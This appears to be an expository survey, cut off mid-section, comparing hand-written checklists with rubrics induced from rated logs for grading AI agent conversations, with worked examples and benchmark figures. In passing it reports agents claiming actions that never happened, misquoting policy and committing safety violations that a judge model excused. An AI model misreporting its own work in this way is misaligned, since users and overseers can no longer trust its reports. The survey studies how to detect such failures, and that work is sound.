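# Rubrics induced from LLM agent conversations, compared with hand-written checklists

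## Judging an agent conversation against a list of criteria

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling software tools and often talking with a user. Companies use agents to answer customers, book travel and repair code, and they want to know which conversations went well. There are too many conversations for people to read, so a second language model often grades them. It can use a list of criteria, which are short statements about the conversation that it marks as true or false. People who know the service can write the list, or a method can extract it from past conversations that users, reviewers or tests have marked as good or bad. Researchers are still working out which approach gives the better list, and for which faults.

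In the 1990s Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed tagging the utterances of spoken dialogues by hand, for instance as repairs of a misunderstanding, and using regression to estimate how much task success and such problems each affected user satisfaction. People chose the features, and the regression determined only their weights. In 2024 Lin, Neville and colleagues, in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, were among the first to have a language model write the features, using conversations that users had rated.

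### A refund conversation and the terms for judging it

Conversation A is an invented example of seven lines.

1. The customer asks for a refund on "my order" and gives no order number.
2. The agent calls the look-up tool for the customer's account.
3. The tool returns two recent orders, a kettle at $38 and a lamp at $61.
4. The agent calls the refund tool for the lamp.
5. The tool returns a confirmation of a $61 refund.
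6. The agent tells the customer that the $61 refund has gone through and will arrive within five days.
7. The agent thanks the customer for their patience and wishes them a pleasant evening.

The agent never asked which order the customer meant. It may have guessed right.

A log is the record of a conversation, including the user's messages, the agent's messages, the tool calls and the tool results. Papers also call it a transcript, trace or trajectory. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the log from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

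The judge is the language model that reads the log and decides whether it meets each criterion, which is one checkable statement about the log. A positive criterion describes behaviour that should raise the score, such as "the agent states the amount of the refund". Conversation A meets it at line 6. A negative criterion describes behaviour that should lower the score, such as "the agent issues a refund before establishing which order the customer means". Conversation A also meets this one, at line 4, which should lower its score. A rubric is a list of criteria with a rule for turning the verdicts into a score, and the choice of rule affects conversation A's score. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for this kind of grading, gives each criterion a positive or negative weight.

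A judge sometimes needs a verdict other than yes or no. No tool call failed in conversation A, so the right verdict on the criterion "when a tool call fails, the agent tells the customer" is "not applicable". Whether the refund went to the intended order is a relevant question, but the log lacks the evidence to answer it. Rao and Callison-Burch give their judge a "cannot assess" verdict for such cases.

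### What a single grade hides

The agent in conversation A guessed that the customer meant the lamp. If the guess was right, a check of the final database passes the agent without showing that it guessed. If the customer meant the kettle, the agent gets the same failing result as one that insulted the customer and refunded nothing.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how often agent runs that pass a benchmark contain other failures. It used τ-bench, which simulates airline and retail customer service and counts a run as a success when the final database matches the expected one. A judge then checked each success on six points: whether the agent obeyed company policy, stated that policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the user's wishes and answered direct questions. Depending on the model, between 27% and 78%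 of the successes failed at least one check. Excluding these runs lowered the retail success rate from 79% to 58% for GPT-5 and from 68% to 16% for Mistral-Large-3, which fell from above Kimi-K2-Thinking to below it. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline cases and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. However, any one violation disqualified a run, so a misquoted rule counted as heavily as a forbidden action.

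Failed runs also differ from one another. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, describe three runs of one spreadsheet task that all failed the official test but met three, five and nine of nine separate requirements. For the last run, the checklist showed progress that the failing grade had hidden, but the saved file was still wrong even though the log supported every item.

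A confident ending can also sway a judge's overall verdict. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied logs in which the agent announced a completed action that the database did not contain. These made up 45% of airline failures and 47% of retail failures on the successor benchmark, τ²-bench. Five judge models were tested on telling these logs from real successes, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, even when given the full task specification. Logs with wording like "successfully" or "all set" scored 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, regardless of what had happened. Lines 6 and 7 of conversation A have the same confident tone.

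Rao and Callison-Burch give three reasons for scoring criteria separately. First, a good impression on one criterion is less likely to affect the scores on the others. Second, developers can compare the judge's scores with people's scores on each criterion and find the unreliable ones. Third, developers can see what to fix, which they can't do from a single overall score.

But a list of criteria does not guarantee reliable judgments. One of Advani's prompts told the judge to verify five completion criteria before answering, and the judge's performance stayed under the same ceiling. The prompt asked for one final verdict, so it did not test scoring each criterion separately, and the judges were models from 2025 or earlier. The result does suggest that listing the right criteria helps little if the judge still checks them against the agent's closing message. Qin and colleagues address this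 by letting their judge count only tool outputs and file contents as evidence, not the agent's own claims.

### Three origins of a list

People write checklists by hand from the task, the rules of the service or their own reading of logs. Anthropic gives an example for a refund request from a frustrated customer. The agent should show empathy, explain the resolution clearly and ground its answer in the policy it looked up. It must verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation, all within ten turns. Conversation A would lose marks on that list for skipping the identity check, but no item covers which order the customer meant. The example is only an illustration, and someone who had read conversation A would surely add that item, but it shows how a sensible checklist can miss a fault that nobody has seen yet.

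A task-generated checklist comes from a model that has read the task text and no log. This saves labour. Qin and colleagues had people set general rules once, after which a model produced 713 criteria for 87 tasks, each with a word-for-word quotation from the task instruction. (Their model also read the official test, so it knew somewhat more than the task text.)

An induced rubric comes from logs and the labels or comments that people or tests have given them. Its criteria describe things agents have done. A behaviour that never occurred in those logs, or that the labels do not reflect, will be missing from the rubric.

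The literature often doesn't distinguish between the last two origins. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "induced" for rubrics that a model wrote from the instruction alone, which are task-generated in the sense used here. On 1,147 pairs of responses, judges were about 27 percentage points less accurate with such rubrics than with human ones. The gap is large, but it doesn't show how a rubric extracted from labelled logs would have done, because the human annotators also worked from the instruction alone and the material was pairs of responses, not agent logs.

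*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library that gathers the published methods, classifies them more finely. "Direct" methods turn a task into questions, "inductive" methods build criteria from feedback and observations, and "deductive" and "interactive" methods start from quality dimensions defined by experts. "Contrastive" methods compare good and bad responses. They induce criteria from real use when given a user's own preference pairs, but by default a model makes up the responses. In a trial on 100 authors' replies to peer reviewers, the direct list tracked the reviewers' ratings slightly better than the inductive one (a correlation of 0.25 against 0.19), but the inductive list better predicted whether a reviewer later changed the rating. With 100 cases, neither difference deserves much weight, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that a result for one kind of list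 holds for the other. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Furuhashi and colleagues that checklists do not consistently help a judge.

Some systems derive criteria from both instructions and logs. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents, first has a model write criteria from the agent's instructions, then shows it a run and asks for new ones. The second prompt warns the model not to penalise the code tags that the agent is required to use. Without such a warning, a model working from logs could mistake a harmless local convention for a fault.

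### The signals from which a method can induce criteria

A thumbs up or down is easy to collect but doesn't explain why the user was satisfied or dissatisfied. Lin and colleagues consider the reason for a user's dissatisfaction just as valuable as knowing that the user is dissatisfied. The rating can also be wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who work with logs from the coding agent OpenHands, note in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* that ratings may reflect surface impressions or accidental clicks, and may miss bugs that users find only later. The customer in conversation A might well click thumbs up after line 7 and discover the following week that the money for the kettle never came.

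A preference pair consists of two responses to the same request and a record of which one a person chose. If one agent asked about the order and the other did not, that difference is easy to see. However, the pair does not show which of several differences decided the choice, and it does not expose a fault that both responses share. Asking people what they value is not a reliable way to find out either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them with how they rated 29,347 responses. Their stated priorities revealed little about the concrete features that their ratings rewarded. Their written feedback revealed more, since people who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings.

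Written comments show whether a reviewer approved of what the agent did and why. In *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025), one reviewer complained that a web agent "did not choose iPhone 14/15", and the method tied the complaint to the moment when the agent picked the iPhone 16 Pro from a menu. Reviewers needed less than five minutes per log. But a typical comment contained only one or two points, and a reviewer's silence about the rest of a log does not mean they approved of it.

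An agent's charm does not affect test outcomes, since a database check does not include its closing message. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, used these outcomes to revise a judge's rubric. The judge passed fewer failed runs with the revised rubric than with a generic hand-written one, but the difference came down to three logs, and overall agreement with the tests did not improve significantly. Test outcomes also do not explain why a run passed or failed, and the tests themselves can be flawed. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench runs that passed by accident because the simulated user ended the conversation before the agent could act. Outside benchmarks, outcomes are also scarce. Wang and colleagues could tell whether the agent's code had survived into the final version for only 4% of their stretches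 of work, and whether the project had accepted the change for 6%.

The log already includes any follow-up messages from users, and these can show what went wrong. If the customer in conversation A had written back "I meant the kettle", that message would have identified the fault exactly. Wang and colleagues found that when users asked the agent to remove or undo its work, the success rate, measured by surviving code, was 13 points lower. But not all users write back, and many dissatisfied ones presumably just leave. Those who do reply are not always fair, and the labelling prompt in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), written for coding logs, has the model mark each reply as reasonable or unreasonable as well as positive or negative. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that training a model on the content of such feedback improved its answers to short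 test questions, but not to longer and more complex ones.

### Four families of criteria, and three measures of a list

Most criteria for agent conversations fall into four families. The examples here fit a refund service.

| Family | What it concerns | A positive criterion | A negative criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Whether the user got what they asked for | The refund went to the order the customer meant | The agent reports a refund that no tool result confirms |
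| Tool use | Which tools the agent called, with what inputs and when | The agent confirmed the order before calling the refund tool | The agent called the refund tool while two orders fitted the request |
| Error handling | What the agent did about failed calls and its own mistakes | After a failed call, the agent explained the problem and offered a next step | The agent repeated a failed call unchanged |
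| Tone | How the agent addressed the user | The agent was courteous throughout | The agent brushed off a complaint |

Conversation A does well on tone and badly on tool use. Error handling does not apply, and the log does not show whether the task succeeded. Sorting rules into categories takes some judgment. A rule about checking identity falls under tool use here because it governs when the agent may make a call, but someone else might reasonably put company policy in its own category.

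A criterion is more useful when its verdicts differ more between successful and failed logs, a property called discrimination. All three agents that Cao and colleagues tested had perfect scores for tone, so tone had no discrimination in that experiment. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that faults such as incomplete work and insufficient testing were associated with success rates 15 to 21 points lower on coding benchmarks.

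Two further measures apply to whole lists. Zhu and colleagues introduced coverage for agent logs. It is the share of points raised by human reviewers that the judge also identifies when applying the rubric. If reviewers raise ten points and the judge's verdicts match seven, coverage is 70%. Zhang and colleagues use rubric recall, the share of criteria in a human reference list that also appear in another list. It can be computed without a log. A list can have perfect recall but poor coverage if the judge misapplies good criteria or the reviewers raise points that the reference list omits.

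## Writing the checklist by hand

A person can start writing a checklist for the refund agent before the agent has served any customers. Most of the work is turning what the company already knows into criteria. The steps usually come in much the same order from project to project.

### From source documents to a tested list

The writer first gathers sources. The task shows what the customer wants, and company policy sets who can get a refund and how large it can be. The law may add a payment deadline. Complaint records show what has gone wrong before, and they would include conversation A if anyone had noticed the guess.

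The writer then splits each requirement into criteria that cover one point each. "The agent verifies the customer and refunds the right order" makes two claims, and a judge who finds only one of them true cannot give a correct verdict. Under the written rules of *π-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks for personal-assistant agents, each item should cover a single requirement wherever possible, and another expert should be able to trace the verdict to concrete evidence. The writer must not leave a check to a judge if a program can do it exactly and reliably.

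Ideally, a second person now drafts a list from the same sources without seeing the first, because someone who reads a finished list tends to check its items and can easily overlook what is missing. For *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 agent tasks, a second author instead reviewed each task and its rubric for correctness, completeness and hints that might give away the answer.

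If two people have each written a draft, they compare them. An item that appears in only one draft may be something the other person forgot, or the two may disagree about what matters. For example, a customer-service manager might want an apology for every delay, while a compliance officer sees no need for one. When the dispute is over wording, both people can apply the criterion to the same few logs and see where their verdicts differ.

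Weights come next, and they are largely a matter of judgment. Ye and colleagues compute the score for a run as

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × recovery).

Completion measures how much of the task the agent did. Recovery is the share of failed tool types that the agent later got to work. Safety is 1 unless the agent takes a forbidden action, which makes it 0, so good work elsewhere cannot make up for a violation. When the team varied the weight on completion from 0.5 to 1.0, the ranking of models by average score hardly changed. However, the main runs had no injected tool failures, and the formula gives full marks for recovery in that case, so this check provides little evidence about whether 0.2 is the right weight for recovery.

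Finally, the writer tries the list on sample logs. Ye and colleagues ran each task on several leading models to see whether the rubric separated success from failure, and revised or dropped the tasks where it did not. The *π-BENCH* annotators also worked out a reference solution for each task and used trial runs to find items that were hard to judge.

A trial can show that a sensible-sounding criterion doesn't separate good agents from weak ones. In 38 of the *Claw-Eval* tasks, the agent advises a simulated client who reveals key facts only when asked. The average number of rounds in a consultation had almost no correlation with a model's pass rate (0.07), so a criterion such as "the agent asks at least three questions" would have been a poor choice. The quality of the model's questions had a correlation of 0.87 with its pass rate, though this is partly because question quality also counts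 towards the score.

### HealthBench: physicians write a list for each conversation

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is the largest well-known example of criteria written by experts. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). A trade article, National Law Review's *HealthBench*, reports 48,562 distinct criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. The physicians wrote each criterion for a specific conversation. A judge applies the criteria to the model's next reply, so HealthBench tests advice and communication but not tool use.

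The lists contain positive criteria for behaviour such as correct advice, and negative criteria for failures such as unsafe instructions or missed warning signs (Dhole, *RubricRAG*, 2026). The score is the total divided by the points available from the positive criteria.

Writing a separate list for every conversation is laborious, and Dhole tested whether the effort improves judgments. Judge models compared a physician's reply with a deliberately poor one, using no criteria, five general ones, a few dozen shared by many conversations, or the list written for that conversation. They picked the physician's reply most reliably with the specific list. With general criteria, they often marked both replies as satisfactory, which produced a tie. But the comparison favours specific lists by design. Dhole produced the poor replies by telling a model to satisfy criteria from unrelated conversations,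 so they were bound to miss the points that mattered in the conversation being judged.

To validate the grading, physicians also judged replies against 34 criteria that apply across many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. The original judge, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 out of 1 against the physicians on macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". Physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and the judge's agreement with them fell within the same range.

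So the judge did about as well as another physician, which is a modest standard. Borgohain and Mariathas, counting by case, found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations of reply and criterion. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", two people marking "met" at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%, so the physicians did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

Newer figures are similar. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians marked the same 911 items and reached 0.756 on the same kind of measure. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.512. Their overall scores for the same case differed by an average of 0.235 on a scale where full marks is 1, so one expert's score for one conversation is a rough guide. On 52 cases that overlap with the original HealthBench data, the judges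 agreed with the physicians slightly less (0.667 to 0.674) than the physicians agreed with each other (0.728).

Better wording would probably fix only a small part of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing context accounted for only about 3% of the variation, and most of the rest was specific to the individual case. For checklist testing, this suggests making sure that graders have all the relevant information before revising the wording again.

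These HealthBench agreement figures cover only the 34 shared criteria. They don't measure how consistently physicians would apply the thousands of criteria that their colleagues wrote for individual conversations.

### MAST: people read the logs and name the failures

Experts can also start from logs. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST, 2025) covers systems in which several language models share a task. Its creators studied 150 logs and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in system design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of the result. To settle the categories, three annotators labelled the same logs independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement across 15 logs was 0.88, measured by kappa.

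That is far above the 0.512 of the two physicians in *JHealthBench-L*, but the comparison isn't fair because the MAST annotators had shaped the definitions together, and 15 logs is a small sample. Their figure shows that people who have talked the categories through can apply them consistently, but a newcomer with only the written definitions might do worse.

Ye and colleagues read 100 failed runs and discussed them as a group until they agreed on eight types of failure. They then wrote a classification prompt for each type and had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 648 combinations of model and task in which all three attempts had failed. Group discussion is faster than independent labelling, but it doesn't measure how often people agree when they label separately, and one confident person can sway the group.

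A taxonomy of failures provides only negative criteria. "The agent declares the task complete with required steps never attempted" can be used as written, but the conditions for success have to come from the task or the policy. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later taxonomy built partly with language models, draws only on incorrect runs and, according to its limitations section, may miss issues in correct ones. Without successful runs for comparison, a researcher also can't tell whether a behaviour causes failure or is simply common.

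### Criteria for tool use, and the evidence behind them

For tool use, the writer must decide what counts as evidence as well as what the agent should do. Ye and colleagues collect three records of every run: the ordinary log; an audit log, in which each simulated service (such as an email system or a calendar) records the requests it receives; and a snapshot of the environment after the agent finishes, including the files it produced.

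In conversation A, neither an audit log nor a snapshot would show which order the customer meant, so a criterion still has to state that the agent should have asked.

The 300 *Claw-Eval* tasks have 2,159 rubric items in total, each either a deterministic check or a judged check. Deterministic checks use code to test exact conditions, such as whether a file exists, a call had the right inputs, or a forbidden action appears in the audit log. Judged checks use a language model to assess qualities such as clarity or sound reasoning.

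Ye and colleagues tested whether a judge could do both jobs. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the full log, with every tool call, and the grading code. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the deterministic checks found, and 15 of the 118 problems with recovering from errors. When the team added the complete audit logs, the judge missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. It had the evidence but failed to apply the rule, and sometimes excused what the agent had done. Human annotators who did not know which system had flagged which case agreed with the deterministic checks on all 12. In a larger test with 14 agent models, the judge missed 37 of 96 violations.

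Gemini 3 Flash is a small, inexpensive model, and a stronger judge might well miss fewer violations. The comparison also counts only violations that the checks flagged, so it would leave out anything harmful an agent did that no rule covered. Even so, the case for using code wherever a rule is exact seems strong, since a code check costs almost nothing to run and doesn't become less accurate over a long log.

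Judges did much better on the open-ended items. On a random sample of 300, their scores matched those of human annotators 95% of the time. Agreement was much lower in HealthBench, probably in part because *Claw-Eval* also attaches a reference to its open-ended items. In one task, the agent has to draw a floor plan from a video, and the reference lists nine objects and the expected number of each. The judge has less to decide there than when it assesses whether medical advice was suitably cautious.

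*π-BENCH* combines 510 judged items with 168 that scripts check. It records the tool name, inputs and result of each tool call. When a judged item depends on tool use, domain experts select in advance which of these records the judge will see, because full histories are long and mostly irrelevant. This keeps the judge focused on the point in question, but the judge can't notice a fault in a record that the experts left out.

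The scripts read the whole tool history. One checks whether the agent ordered two units of a certain product. It looks for a successful order, uses the order number to find a later call that displays that order, and checks the product and quantity shown there. An agent that placed the right order but never displayed it would therefore lose two of the four points. That may be a fair penalty for not checking the order, but the checklist writer should choose it deliberately. An audit log from the shop would let the script verify the purchase either way.

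Exact checks can also be too strict. In one *π-BENCH* task, an agent handled a legal handover well and lost marks mainly because its tool calls did not match the expected text. Overall, three experts who audited 120 runs disagreed with 2.66% of the checklist verdicts.

### Rules that nobody has broken and habits that nobody expected

An expert can forbid something that no agent has done yet. The refund company can write "the agent never reveals another customer's address" on the first day, because the harm is obvious without an example. Ye and colleagues wrote 125 such rules for 86 of their tasks. Each rule forbids an action unless a stated condition holds. For example, the agent must not close a support ticket before the problem is solved or delete a calendar event that the request doesn't cover.

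One task closely resembles conversation A. An email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, and the contact list contains three people called Zhang in different departments. Writing to any of them without asking first breaks the rule and reduces the score to zero. The task's author foresaw this mistake and designed the task to test for it. Nine of 14 models got zero on all three attempts.

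Most violations were rarer. The checks found the 27 safety violations among more than 2,000 logs from five models, so a rubric induced from 50 logs could easily lack the rule. This is the strongest argument for having people write at least the safety criteria.

Experts are not as good at predicting how agents fail in ordinary use. Someone writing tool-use criteria might well begin with "the agent chooses the right tool", which would probably have caught few of the 648 failures that Ye and colleagues classified. Choosing a tool that could not do the job was the main problem in only 2.5% of them. Acting on an assumption without reading the available data accounted for 21.9%, and entering a wrong value in an otherwise valid call for 17.6%. A model assigned these labels and gave each failure only one, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap is wide.

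Smaller habits are harder still to anticipate. A refund agent might ask for an order number that the customer has already given, or repeat the whole returns policy in every message. Policy documents rarely mention these habits, and a writer may think of them only after seeing them. Two auditors judged that 96% of a sample of 180 *Claw-Eval* rubrics adequately covered the key conditions for success. That is reassuring about the main requirements, but it doesn't establish that the rubrics would cover everything a person reading the logs would object to.

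### The cost in money and time

Trial runs are cheap. Ye and colleagues report prices of $0.05 to $0.63 per run for seven models on their general office tasks. Running one task once on all seven models would cost about $2.40, and running all 161 general tasks that way would cost about $380.

Expert time is the larger expense. At one minute each, which is probably optimistic, the 60,896 physician verdicts in the HealthBench data would have taken about 1,000 hours, not counting the time to write the criteria. Dhole considers it infeasible in deployment to write a list by hand for every query. A company with thousands of refund conversations a day would have to write one list for all of them, and would lose some of the specificity that made the physicians' lists useful.

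## Inducing criteria from conversations marked good or bad

When a user gives a conversation a thumbs up, a model can read the conversation and suggest why. Reasons that recur across many conversations can then become criteria. SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics), a 2024 method from Lin and colleagues at Microsoft, works this way. Later researchers have extended it or used it for comparison.

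### From thumbs to two lists

SPUR consists of three GPT-4 prompts. The first gives GPT-4 one conversation that ended in a thumbs up and asks for at most three reasons, drawn from the text alone, why the user seemed satisfied. GPT-4 can answer "none" if the user's messages express no satisfaction. For a conversation that ended in a thumbs down, the prompt asks about dissatisfaction instead.

The second prompt merges the reasons, many of which make the same point in different words. There were too many for GPT-4 to read at once, so Lin and colleagues supplied them in batches of 100. GPT-4 writes a list of up to ten criteria from the first batch. It then receives the second batch with that list and writes a new one, and so on until the batches run out. Reasons for satisfaction and dissatisfaction go through the process separately, which gives ten positive and ten negative criteria.

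Each version of this running list replaces the last, so a good criterion from an early batch can disappear in a later rewrite. SPUR also has no step that checks whether the final criteria predict the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In the third prompt, GPT-4 scores a new conversation. It answers yes or no to each of the 20 criteria, and rates each "yes" from 1 to 10 for how much the behaviour is likely to affect the user's overall satisfaction. A "no" counts as 0. The score is

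score = sum of the positive ratings − sum of the negative ratings,

so it can range from −100 to 100. Suppose the customer in conversation A had written back, "Thanks, but I meant the kettle." The judge might give 4 for "the user thanks the agent" and 8 for "the user points out an error", for a total of −4.

Without that message, SPUR has little evidence to use. In the scoring prompt, the judge is instructed to evaluate the user's messages and to read the agent's only for context. In conversation A the customer only asks for a refund, so the hasty refund call at line 4 would probably not affect the score. The first prompt also focuses on what users expressed, so a criterion about tool calls is likely to emerge only if users complained about the effects of those calls.

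### SPUR's results in 2024

Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on 50,000 anonymised conversations with Bing Copilot and on three public datasets of 1,100 to 1,700 conversations each. MWOZ and SGD cover tasks such as bookings, and ReDial covers film recommendations. The public datasets had satisfaction labels for individual turns, so they converted these into one label per conversation. When a conversation had both satisfied and dissatisfied turns, they kept the first of these labels and cut the conversation where the labels first conflicted, so a conversation that started well and ended badly counted as satisfied.

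SPUR learned its criteria from about 400 Bing conversations and roughly 60 to 80 from each public dataset. The scores below are weighted F1 scores from 0 to 100, which combine the accuracy of a judge's labels with the share of true cases it finds.

| Judge | Bing Copilot | MWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with SPUR's criteria | 75.4 | 59.0 | 72.6 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4 with no criteria | 68.3 | 53.6 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
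| GPT-4 with two labelled examples | 61.9 | 44.8 | 66.2 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked features | 57.7 | 38.1 | 54.4 | 49.5 |

The induced criteria helped on all four datasets, though hardly at all on SGD. GPT-4 did worse with the hand-picked features than with no list. But those features came from a 2020 study by Bodigutla and colleagues and were the same for every dataset, so people who knew each service might have written a much better checklist.

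SPUR's criteria did not transfer well to other datasets either. When Lin and colleagues replaced the Bing list with one learned from each dataset, F1 rose by 20.8% on MWOZ, 9.5% on SGD and 9.2% on ReDial. On MWOZ, 14 of the 20 criteria were new.

SPUR's advantage was greatest when labels were scarce. With more training data, a simple regression that combined the 20 ratings with an embedding, a list of numbers representing a text's meaning, did better. The researchers stopped retraining SPUR at 10,000 conversations because of the cost. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the size of these gains is a poor guide to how much a current judge would gain.

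Lin and colleagues trained two lightweight classifiers to detect gratitude and negative feedback in users' messages, and ran them on live Bing traffic for a week. Users gave more of their praise through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and more of their criticism in words. A method that starts from these ratings may therefore capture too few of the failures that users complain about.

### Changes for a debugging assistant

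Users don't always compliment or complain. In *RUBICON*, Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues (2024) worked with an assistant that helps C# programmers find errors, and they expected SPUR's criteria to be less useful when users don't reveal how they feel. Like SPUR, their method comes from Microsoft and runs on GPT-4. It keeps SPUR's general outline but changes most of the steps.

They first added domain instructions to the prompt that extracts reasons. These describe the assistant's job, which is to understand the bug, ask for missing information, investigate and offer a solution. The instructions are meant to keep a pleasant conversation that gets nowhere from being counted as a success.

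The same prompt includes a question about what the user did to help or hinder progress. In one conversation, the assistant asked for a file path and some code, the user supplied neither, and the assistant repeated its earlier advice. Reasons like this helped the developers spot two design problems: users had no easy way to give the assistant new files, and some confused it with other assistants in the same program. The criterion "the user provides the information requested" may predict success, but an agent graded on it could lose marks for something the user failed to do.

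For the merging step, Biyani and colleagues gave GPT-4 the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of conversation. A speaker should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, say only what is true and supported, stay relevant, and be clear and orderly. The maxims are supposed to draw attention to faults that a list of user reactions would miss, such as digression or confusion, but they may also make criteria vaguer. In the paper's example, a criterion about ignoring the user's requested format became one about responses that are "not aligned with the user's expectations". The researchers prefer the second version because it explains the breakdown better, but the first would probably be easier for a judge to apply.

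RUBICON also replaces the running list with a growing pool. GPT-4 sees the criteria from earlier batches and adds only new ones, so no later batch can erase a good criterion. Each criterion must be a simple sentence with one verb, because complicated ones led to inconsistent verdicts. GPT-4 then removes near-duplicates from the pool, so that a fault such as the assistant repeating its advice doesn't count twice.

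The judge rates its agreement with each criterion on a five-point scale, which Biyani and colleagues convert to a number from 0 to 10. They put a minus sign in front of the number for negative criteria. For a list R and a conversation c, the score is

NetSAT(R, c) = Σ eval(s, c) + Σ eval(d, c),

where s runs over the positive criteria, with values from 0 to 10, and d over the negative ones, with values from −10 to 0. As in SPUR, ten of each give a range from −100 to 100. A criterion that doesn't apply gets the middle rating, "neutral", which is worth 5 points or −5. In conversation A, where no tool failed, a positive criterion about handling failed calls would thus add 5 points that the agent had not earned.

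### Choosing ten and ten

Trying every possible list would take far too long. A pool of 50 positive criteria, for instance, contains about ten billion sets of ten. Biyani and colleagues instead use a greedy search, which starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds whichever criterion improves it most, stopping at ten positive and ten negative criteria. The search is fast but can miss a better combination.

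Two terms measure how good a list is. The separation term is the average score of the good conversations minus the average score of the bad ones, so a larger value is better.

Separation between the average scores of good and bad conversations can mislead on its own. Suppose there are four good conversations and four bad ones. One list of criteria gives every good conversation 10 and every bad one −10. Another gives the good ones 40, 40, −20 and −20, and every bad one −10. The averages differ by 20 with both lists, but the second ranks half of the good conversations below all the bad ones.

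The sharpness term addresses this problem. For every possible cut-off score, RUBICON calculates the share of conversations above it that are really good and the share of those below it that are really bad. Ideally, both shares become high within a short distance of the cut-off, leaving few conversations in an uncertain middle zone. RUBICON plots the shares and compares them with ideal S-shaped curves centred halfway between the average scores of the good and bad conversations. The term is the sum of the squared differences, so a smaller value is better.

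The paper is inconsistent about how to combine the terms. Its printed algorithm chooses the criterion that maximises

separation + α × sharpness error,

where α is a positive weight, while the text says that the method minimises this sum. Neither version makes sense. Maximising the sum rewards a blurred boundary between good and bad conversations, and minimising it rewards a small gap between them. The intended objective must be to maximise

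separation − α × sharpness error,

and the results suggest that the researchers' code did something like this. They chose α by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting on part of the training data and checking on the rest.

### What happened when the researchers removed each change

The data were 100 real debugging conversations, half for learning and half for testing. Two of the researchers labelled them good or bad. They agreed on 17 of the 20 conversations that both labelled independently, so some of the labels are debatable.

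Biyani and colleagues then removed parts of the prompts and separately tried other ways of selecting criteria from the same pool. In the table, "yield" is the share of test conversations whose scores fall in a range where at least 90% of the labels are right.

| Version | Separation | Yield | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RUBICON | 27.4 | 84% | 76% |
| Prompts without Grice's maxims and the user's part | 23.7 | 72% | 64% |
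| Prompts without domain instructions | 17.9 | 66% | 52% |
| Prompts without any of these | 15.7 | 62% | 50% |
| Selection by separation only | 29.7 | 74% | 76% |
| Selection by each criterion's own total score | 24.2 | 74% | 74% |
| Selection by a bandit method | 23.6 | 68% | 72% |

(A bandit method saves effort by testing the most promising candidates more often.)

The prompts made a bigger difference than the selection method. Removing the domain instructions lowered accuracy by 24 points, or 12 of the 50 test conversations. The alternative selection methods got at most two fewer conversations right than the full version. Adding the sharpness term left accuracy unchanged and slightly reduced separation. It raised the yield, as intended, but by only ten points, or five conversations.

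The version with neither set of instructions labelled all 50 test conversations good, but its yield was 62%, so its scores must have ranked the conversations fairly well, with the cut-off in the wrong place. This also suggests that the researchers used the test labels to calculate the yield. If so, the yields are probably too high for every version. The experiment can't separate the effect of Grice's maxims from that of considering the user's part, because the researchers removed both together.

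### Criteria from preference pairs

Other methods induce criteria from preference pairs instead of thumbs. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from an existing training method called constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses by a written list of principles, or constitution. They reverse the process, looking for the principles that would best reproduce judgments people have already made. Formally, they want the list c that maximises

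agreement(original choices, choices a model makes using c),

with at most n principles in the list.

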